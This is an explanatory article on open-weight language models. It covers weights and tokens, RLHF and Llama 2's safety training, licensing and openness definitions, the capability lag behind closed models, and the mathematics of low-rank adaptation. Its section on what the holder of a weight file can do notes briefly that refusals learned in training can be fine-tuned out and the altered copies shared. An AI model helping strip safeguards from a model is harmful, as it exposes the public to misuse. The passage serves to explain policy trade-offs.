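# Open-weight large language models: fine-tuning, agents, safety research and the trade-offs of open release

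## What it means to publish a model's weights

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Examples include Llama 2, which the American company Meta released in July 2023; R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025; and Kimi K3, which DeepSeek's competitor Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model at its release. The main models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the output. Some laws treat open and closed models differently, and in July 2026 dozens of technology companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics argues in *Openness as Antidote* that, given these stakes, sound policy needs a precise account of what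 "open" covers.

### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the specification that accompanies the download. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Ordinary software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building an essay or computer program one token at a time.

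The weights determine the probabilities. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and the feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. Most of the computation in both parts is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ is a rectangular grid of numbers that turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y = Wx$. If $x$ has $d$ entries and $y$ has $k$, the grid holds $k \times d$ weights.

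Moonshot's K3 has 93 layers. In 92 of them, Moonshot split the feed-forward part into 896 "experts", of which 16 run for any one token. Each expert has three matrices measuring 3,584 by 3,072, with about 11 million weights per matrix. Across all the experts in those 92 layers, that comes to roughly 2.7 trillion weights, nearly all of the model's 2.8 trillion. Anyone who later modifies such a model changes the numbers in matrices like these, or adds to them.

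### From base model to chat model

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and at each position compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The quantity to bring down is

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_w(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights together, $T$ for the number of tokens, and $p_w$ for the probability that the model gave to the true next token $x_t$. An algorithm works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that $L$ falls, makes the change, and moves on to the next batch of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, since exam papers look like that too.

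Two further stages usually turn a base model into a chat model. First the developer trains it on example conversations with good answers, using the same loss. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chat model's weights so that its answers score higher. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the training raises the average of

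$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities of that answer under the current model and under the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from that starting point. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd text that the reward model overrates.

Recent training recipes have more stages. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, describes how Moonshot trained the model on supervised examples, used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialised versions, and then trained a single model to imitate them.

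The model also learns to refuse during these later stages, when the developer trains it on examples of declining dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same matrices as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate module, so anyone who can change the matrices can change it.

### What the holder of the file can do

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are "publicly available for download". Releasing the weights is enough to meet this definition, whatever the price or licence terms and whether or not the training data and training code are also released. To run the model, a user also needs its architecture (the plan of its layers and matrix sizes)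 and its inference code, which PBS describes as "the instructions that run the model".

A customer of a closed model sends text to a server and gets text back. The developer can monitor and filter that traffic, and can change or retire the model at any time. The developer has no such control over copies of the weights that others have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model offline on their own machines, which suits a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records elsewhere, or a site with no reliable connection. If they don't have the machines, they can rent them or choose among competing hosting services.

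They can also inspect the model, reading any weight and recording any intermediate vector while it runs. Tse and colleagues point out that some research into the inner workings of models needs this access, which a closed model's interface does not provide. Being able to read the weights is still far from understanding them, because a grid of 11 million numbers comes without labels. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on how much their makers disclose, calls the weights "the most inscrutable component".

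Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune them, often with little compute through low-rank adaptation, or store them in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. They can also copy the result, so one person who trains the refusals out of a model can give copies to any number of people who could not have done so themselves.

Finally, they can keep it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. This protects businesses and laboratories that depend on a particular model, but it also makes flaws harder to fix. The host of a closed model can repair a flaw for every user at once, whereas a flawed open model stays in use until each person running it replaces it.

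### Open-source AI is a stricter standard

In software, "open source" means that people receive the human-readable source code and the right to use, alter and redistribute it. Companies have often applied the term to models released with little more than their weights. Security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024) suggested calling these "open weights" instead in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. One of his readers compared weights to machine code, which would make publishing them similar to giving away a compiled program while keeping its source private. The comparison is only partly right, because fine-tuning makes weights much easier to modify usefully than a compiled program.

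The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. An open-source AI system must leave everyone free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to release three things under suitable terms:

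- the parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough "that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Data information means a full description of all the training data, including any the developer cannot share, along with lists of the data that is available publicly or from third parties and where to get it. An open-weight release only has to provide the weights.

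The third item is the contested one. The definition accepts a description of the data where the data themselves cannot be released, while *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source" for systems that publish the data. OpenUK's *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (2025) quotes the drafters of a separate Open Weight Definition, who object that "for AI, the data is the source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that it expects developers to share all the data they legally can. The disagreement is then only about data withheld for legal or privacy reasons. For example, a developer who trained on hospital records could meet OSI's standard but fail the stricter one.

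Olmo, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, is the clearest example of what the extra material allows, because Ai2 publishes the models' training data and intermediate snapshots of their weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and then forget them. Nobody could have traced that process through the original training with only the finished weights.

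Few prominent developers go this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe that OSI's AI definition requires. Mozilla lists OSI's older software definition alongside the comparison, and that definition has no such requirement, but the finding still holds under the AI definition. The comparison covers well-known releases, not all of them. Exceptions include Olmo and a national model that, according to Mozilla's introduction, a Swiss consortium released with its data and training code.

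There are many ways to release a model between closed and fully open, and several groups have tried to classify them. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes two attempts: Irene Solaiman's gradient of six steps from fully closed to fully open, and the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three tiers by the code, data and documentation that come with them. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* presents a third, which rates each component separately instead of using a single scale. That seems the better approach, since parts of the same release can differ in openness. Moonshot, for instance, put engineering code for K3 under standard open-source licences and the weights under a more restrictive one.

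### Access that stops short of the file

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model and runs it on its own servers. This can resemble open weights because the customer can change the model, but the developer keeps the weights and can screen the examples, monitor use and end the service.

Under restricted research access, a developer gives the weights to approved people who agree to conditions. Meta offered the first LLaMA to researchers on such terms in February 2023. Within weeks, copies were circulating on file-sharing networks, and the public could download the model without Meta's permission.

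| Arrangement | Run offline | Read the weights | Change the weights | Keep after withdrawal | Retrain from the original recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, ordinary customer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paid fine-tuning service | No | No | Within the developer's rules | No | No |
| Restricted research access to the file | Yes | Yes | As agreed | Not lawfully, if the agreement ends | Rarely |
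| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-source AI (OSI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approximately, given the computing power |

### Hard cases

DeepSeek released R1 under the highly permissive MIT licence but withheld the training data. R1 is therefore open-weight but not open-source AI, despite its licence. Many models combine a permissive licence with undisclosed training data. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence that OSI approves for software, but warns that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI.

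K3 has tighter terms. Moonshot AI lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model. But a company must reach a separate agreement before any commercial use if it hosts models for others and its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Requiring permission violates the first of OSI's freedoms. K3 is still "open-weight", the term Moonshot uses, because anyone can download it.

It is harder to judge whether weights have been published when users must fill in a form before downloading them. Some developers ask for a name and acceptance of the licence before they release the file, and Mozilla's comparison has an intermediate mark for "partial / gated" releases. The sensible test is whether the developer turns people away. If nearly everyone who fills in the form gets the file, the developer has a record of who took a copy but very little control over it, since any recipient can pass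 the file on. If the developer picks among applicants, the arrangement is really research access. Licence terms don't settle whether weights have been published either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers often have little power to enforce them, and treats the technical availability of the weights as the more pressing concern. For example, researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model without Meta's authorisation.

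A model is closed until its weights can be downloaded, even if its developer has promised to release them. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised its weights by 27 July, a deadline that hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) tracked with a countdown clock. Moonshot released them on 27 July. Quartz (2026) reported at the start of August that customers could use Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max through the company's cloud, with weights to follow the next week, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that they did. During those intervals, nobody outside the companies could run either model on their own hardware, inspect its weights or keep a copy, and either company could still have changed its mind.

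The last case is a model that almost nobody can run. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the K3 download as 1.56 terabytes. The hosting company Northflank (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends serving the model on clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. K3 still meets the definition, but the people who can use the abilities that come with the file are mainly those in organisations with a data centre or the money to rent one. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to concentrate among well-resourced actors for the same reason.

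Everyone else depends on hosting companies. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 when its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Their customers can switch providers, which customers of a closed model often can't do, but they still send their text to someone else's server. Those who want to run a model on their own hardware can use a smaller one and accept weaker results. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below.

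## Llama 2 and the open models that followed it

Llama 2 is long out of date, but it is still a useful example of an open release because Meta described in detail how it trained the model, including the safeguards. Meta released it five months after its predecessor, LLaMA, which the company had not meant to be open.

### The first LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the inference code under an open-source licence but gave out the weights case by case, for non-commercial research. On 3 March someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, and they spread through a link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests three days later. Hugging Face, whose website hosts most openly released models, removed its copies, but nobody could remove the ones on people's own machines.

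In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. LLaMA was only a base model, though, so people who wanted an assistant had to train one from it.

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions. They had one of OpenAI's models generate the training examples instead of paying people to write them. IBM's *What is Llama 2?* puts the computing cost at $600 and describes the results as competitive with GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative from the same month, was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Its developers later moved it to Llama 2, and *Characteristic AI Agents via Large Language Models* (2024) tested that version. Both projects imitated the style of a closed model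 by training on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Meta's research licence for LLaMA ruled out commercial use, so businesses couldn't lawfully build products on Alpaca or the original Vicuna.

### What Meta released in July 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and this time allowed commercial use. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team", that is, to have people try to provoke harmful answers before the public could.

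Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of text, 40% more than it used for LLaMA, and almost 90% of the text was English. Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 tokens at a time, twice as many as LLaMA. Training all four sizes took 3.3 million hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips, over half of it for the largest model. Touvron and colleagues describe the text only as a new mix of publicly available data that includes nothing from Meta's own products, so outsiders could not rebuild the dataset.

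Meta removed some sites that hold a lot of personal information from the training data but chose not to filter out hateful or abusive text, which a classifier found in about 0.2% of documents. Meta reasoned that a model that has seen such text is better at detecting it and needs fewer examples in later safety training. But the base models had no safety training. Touvron and colleagues advise developers to deploy them only after substantial safety tuning, though anyone could download them and skip that step.

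### How Meta trained the chat models to be safe

In the first stage of fine-tuning, Meta's contractors wrote prompts and good answers to them, including refusals and careful replies to dangerous requests. The team found that a few thousand good examples worked better than millions from outside datasets, and stopped collecting them at 27,540. When they checked 180 of the human answers against the model's own, the model's were often as good, so they decided to spend more of the budget on having people compare the model's answers.

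For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these. In the safety part of the work, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and picked the safer reply. The team then trained reward models to predict the choices, by minimising

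$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead of the other's. The margin $m$ is larger when the annotator had a strong preference, so clear cases push the scores further apart.

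Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, would be helpful to the person asking but unsafe, and a single score would have to average the two judgments. During training, Meta used the safety score as the reward for prompts from the safety set and for any answer that scored as clearly unsafe, and the helpfulness score for everything else.

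The reward models were imperfect. On held-out comparisons, the safety model matched annotators' preferences 64.5% of the time, rising to 94.3% when annotators had marked one answer as significantly better. Some of the remaining mismatches were close calls on which people also disagree.

The team improved the chat model over five rounds. In the early rounds, the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned both it and the smaller models on the highest-scoring answer to each. Later the team added the reinforcement learning described in the previous section. They also generated answers with an added instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

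By the standards of 2023 the results were good for an open model, but well short of the best closed one:

| Test, as reported in July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 56.8 | 57.1 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 29.9 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Meta also had people compare the largest chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2 won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, so the two were about equal. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and coding was Llama 2's weakest area. In a separate test with about 2,000 adversarial prompts, raters found fewer safety violations from Llama 2's chat models than from other open models. Touvron and colleagues warn that the raters applied content standards that probably favoured Meta's models, and that all testing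 was in English.

### The licence

The Llama 2 Community License let people use, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, including in commercial products. Under its best-known exception, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Companies that passed the threshold later were unaffected. In practice the clause kept a handful of Meta's largest rivals from using the models without permission.

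Everyone else had to follow an acceptable use policy, which banned uses such as terrorism, weapons development, military applications, fraud and unlicensed medical or legal practice. The licence also forbade using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except derivatives of Llama 2. A group could therefore repeat the Alpaca method with Llama 2 as the teacher only if the student was also a Llama 2 model. Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, allowing such training if the new model's name started with "Llama".

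Meta called Llama 2 open source. The researcher Nathan Lambert praised the release in *Llama 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, but corrected the headline a day later to make clear that the model was not truly open source. The restrictions on its use alone disqualify it, and Meta also did not disclose the training data.

### From Llama to DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

Meta superseded Llama 2 with Llama 3, which it released in April 2024 and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the 8-billion-parameter version as nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. That July, Llama 3.1 raised the top size to 405 billion parameters. Llama 4 followed in April 2025, with the divided feed-forward layers that K3 also uses, but its launch went badly. Meta advertised a score from LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, but the score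 belonged to an unreleased variant tuned for conversation. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

By then DeepSeek had released R1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In a January 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Ege Erdil of that research group described R1 as rivalling OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 30 times lower cost. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) traces much of China's later progress in open models to R1's release. According to Hugging Face (2026), the Chinese search company Baidu published no models on the Hugging Face site in 2024 and over 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before.

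Chinese models quickly took the lead from Llama among open models. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people discussed had almost always been Llamas, but that over the previous twelve months all of them had come from China. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main open language models, report that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025.

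Alibaba's Qwen family gained the most. It is updated often and comes in many sizes, including models small enough for a laptop. Moonshot and several others have concentrated on very large models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), summarises Hugging Face's figures for January to July 2026. The largest Chinese open model released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while in five of the seven months the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in that period were adaptations of Chinese models, and this dependence has become a political issue in Washington.

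### Meta's return

Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best models in April 2026. Its new model, Muse Spark, which replaced Llama in Meta's assistants, was closed. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of an updated version as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. According to the news aggregator AiSeek (2026), it was the second open model in the series, after the 30-billion-parameter Glimmer, and by far the larger.

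Muse Spark Open accepts images as well as text and has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are used for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. That is enough for at most about ten bits per weight, so the model would not fit at the common sixteen bits.

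Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and reported that the model met the thresholds in its own risk framework. The licence again limits commercial use, though many developers can use the model for free. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta is keeping its strongest model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. In 2023 the company withheld only a mid-sized version of Llama 2. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, describes the release as a reversal, though it is only partial because Meta did not release Muse Wonder.

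### Counting derivatives and downloads

Hugging Face counts the models on its site that derive from each family. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as reporting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in August 2026. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as the Llama repositories, which puts Llama at about 32,000. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that Qwen had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

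These figures are hard to reconcile with an older count in Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, which gives Qwen over 113,000 derivatives by mid-2025, against 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. According to the August report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day from January to July 2026, or roughly 38,000 to 45,000 in all. Subtracting that from 151,448 leaves 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of 2026, which would mean no growth in the second half of 2025. Either the older count dates from the end of 2025 or Hugging Face changed its method, but the ranking is the same in both cases.

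Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a higher number in August, saying that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months. The same article reports Hugging Face's download figures for 2026 as 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. These download figures aren't directly comparable because Alibaba's is self-reported, covers a different period, and may include downloads from other sites.

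Counts of derivatives and downloads can mislead even when the method is consistent. A derivative can be a serious product or a compressed copy that somebody uploaded and forgot. In Hugging Face's August figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters made up 83% of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion only 1%. A family can therefore lead in downloads without having the strongest model. A very capable model can also have few downloads because most of its users reach it through a hosting company. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax had quite limited adoption, despite the attention their models received.

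### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated that the best open model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

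The result depends heavily on how Epoch defined "significantly". Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the data and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This threshold favors open models, because one that is probably still a little behind can count as level. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

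Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 and came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had been available since 18 November 2025. By the strict rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. It might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro by the looser rule, since a two-point lead is within the uncertainty.

A lag also depends on when one measures it. The developer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses another index and measures only on an open model's release date. By that method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached the same score 3.4 months earlier. But an open model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it. If its lag at release is $g$ months and the next leading open model arrives $n$ months later, the average over that time is

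$$g + \frac{n}{2}.$$

If a new leader appears every three months, a lag of 3.4 months at release becomes an average of 4.9 months once the wait between leaders is counted. Epoch's daily average includes this wait, unlike yaroslavvb's figure.

Hugging Face's range of two to five months comes from its autumn report, which Reynolds (2026) presents as *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*. According to 凤凰网, the report uses a composite ranking called AI World and compares leading open models with closed models that reached similar scores earlier. Accepting "similar" scores shortens the lag, as Epoch's looser rule does. The report is also the most recent of these sources, and Epoch's estimate predates Kimi K3.

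| Estimate | When an open model counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of resamples, averaged over every day | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, stricter rule | Best estimate strictly higher, averaged over every day | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Same score or lower than an earlier closed model, on release day | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Reynolds, November 2026 | Similar score on a composite ranking | 2 to 5 months |

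On these figures, the gap is not clearly closing. Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. Open models have still improved greatly. On Epoch's index, Llama 2 70B scores 113 and the original GPT-4 scores 126, both far below K2.6. It is surprising that open developers have kept pace, given how much less computing power they use. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about seven times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026.

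The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The four-month estimate also leaves out models that closed developers have built but not released. The lag varies widely between tasks. In one test of designing a web page from a single request, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at less than a tenth of the price per token. In Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, open models were about seven months behind, and the lag in cyber capabilities was similar.

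Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models are usually more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks capture poorly. He expects this to matter most to people who bring a model new problems all day, such as office workers using an assistant. He expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automated work, where a business can check in advance that a model does the job.

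## Low-rank adaptation: how it works and what it costs

Stanford researchers made Alpaca by updating all of the roughly 7 billion weights in the smallest LLaMA model. This method, full fine-tuning, takes about eight times as much memory as storing the model and produces a new file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the released weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A developer can use LoRA to adapt a model of that size on one consumer graphics processor (GPU) and share the result as a file of a few megabytes.

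### Why full fine-tuning takes so much memory

Fine-tuning on example text minimises the same loss as pretraining. For each batch, the training software computes the gradient of the loss, which contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with very different gradients still move in steps of similar size.

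All of this normally has to fit in GPU memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per weight for the common set-up in which most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers:

- 2 bytes for the weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, precise enough to register very small adjustments;
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 32 bits each.

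Full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, while running a model at 16-bit precision takes only 2. Llama 2 7B has 6.74 billion weights, so it takes 13.5 GB to store at 16 bits and about 108 GB to fine-tune fully. The largest A100, the chip Meta used to train the model, has 80 GB.

The 16 bytes are a convention, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses, and some set-ups use less by storing the optimizer's numbers at lower precision. The count also leaves out activations, the intermediate vectors that the software saves as it runs the model and later uses to compute gradients. The memory they take up depends on how much text is in each batch. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at 60 GB, more than twice the 24 GB for everything else. Recomputing most activations instead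 of saving them cut that to about 8 GB but took a third more computation. The memory figures below exclude activations unless otherwise noted.

### Two thin matrices in place of one large one

Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ has as many entries as $W$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze $W$ and restricted the change to the product of two much smaller matrices. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer computes

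$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and $r$ is a small number such as 8. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, and the two together, for every adapted matrix in the model, make up the adapter.

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can act in. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column. Multiplying the row by the input $x$ gives how far $x$ points in one direction, and the layer adds that multiple of the column to its output. A rank-8 change is the sum of eight such changes, and it has no effect on an input that doesn't point in any of the eight directions. Storing the change takes $r(d+k)$ weights instead of $dk$. If $r$ were as large as the smaller of $d$ and $k$, the product $BA$ could represent any change, but storing $A$ and $B$ would save no weights.

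Hu and colleagues start with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so training begins from exactly the released model. Setting both matrices to zero would also do that, but the model would never learn. To see why, write $G$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the whole adapted matrix. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G.$$

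If $A$ and $B$ both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would change. Starting with a random $A$ and only $B$ at zero lets the first step change $B$, and $A$ can change from the second step on. The software never has to build $G$, which would be as large as $W$. For a single token, $G = g x^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output, so $GA^{\top} = g(Ax)^{\top}$, the product of a vector with $d$ entries and one with only $r$.

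The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. Hu and colleagues found that with Adam, changing $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, the size of the optimizer's steps, so they set it to the first rank they tried and left it there. Dividing by $r$ is more useful because each of the $r$ row-and-column pairs receives the same expected change at the first step, and without the division a higher rank would mean a larger jump. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines, tested this in 2025 with $\alpha$ fixed at 32. The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, so a developer can try a different rank without searching for a new learning rate. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, a difference that Schulman and colleagues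 could not adequately explain.

After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and saving the result. The merged matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the model runs at its original speed. Subtracting the same product restores the original matrix, and adding another adapter's product then switches the model to another task. The developer can instead keep the adapter separate and do a small extra multiplication for every token, which lets several adapters run on one copy of the model.

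### LoRA and its rivals on GPT-3

Before LoRA, one way to fine-tune a model by training only a few weights was to insert adapter layers, small extra layers between the existing ones. (LoRA's added weights are also called an "adapter", but they run alongside a matrix, not after it.) Adapter layers hold few weights, but they slow the model down because a GPU has to finish one layer before it starts the next. Hu and colleagues timed this on GPT-2 medium. With a single short input, one pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapter layers and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. With 32 longer inputs at once, adapter layers added only 2 to 3% to the time. The slowdown therefore matters most for a service that answers one user at a time.

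Another method, prefix tuning, places artificial tokens next to the user's text and, instead of matrices, trains the vectors that represent those tokens, or the vectors at their positions in every layer. The tokens reduce how much other text the model can handle. On GPT-3, accuracy also fell when Hu and colleagues used more than 256 of them, or more than 32 in the version that trains vectors in every layer.

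"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" compared fine-tuning methods on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 was a closed model, but the team worked at Microsoft and could change its weights. The tests were WikiSQL, in which the model turns English questions into database queries; MultiNLI, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another; and SAMSum, in which it summarises chats and is scored on how much its summaries overlap with human ones.

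| Method | Weights trained | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| Prefix tuning, input only | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Prefix tuning, every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

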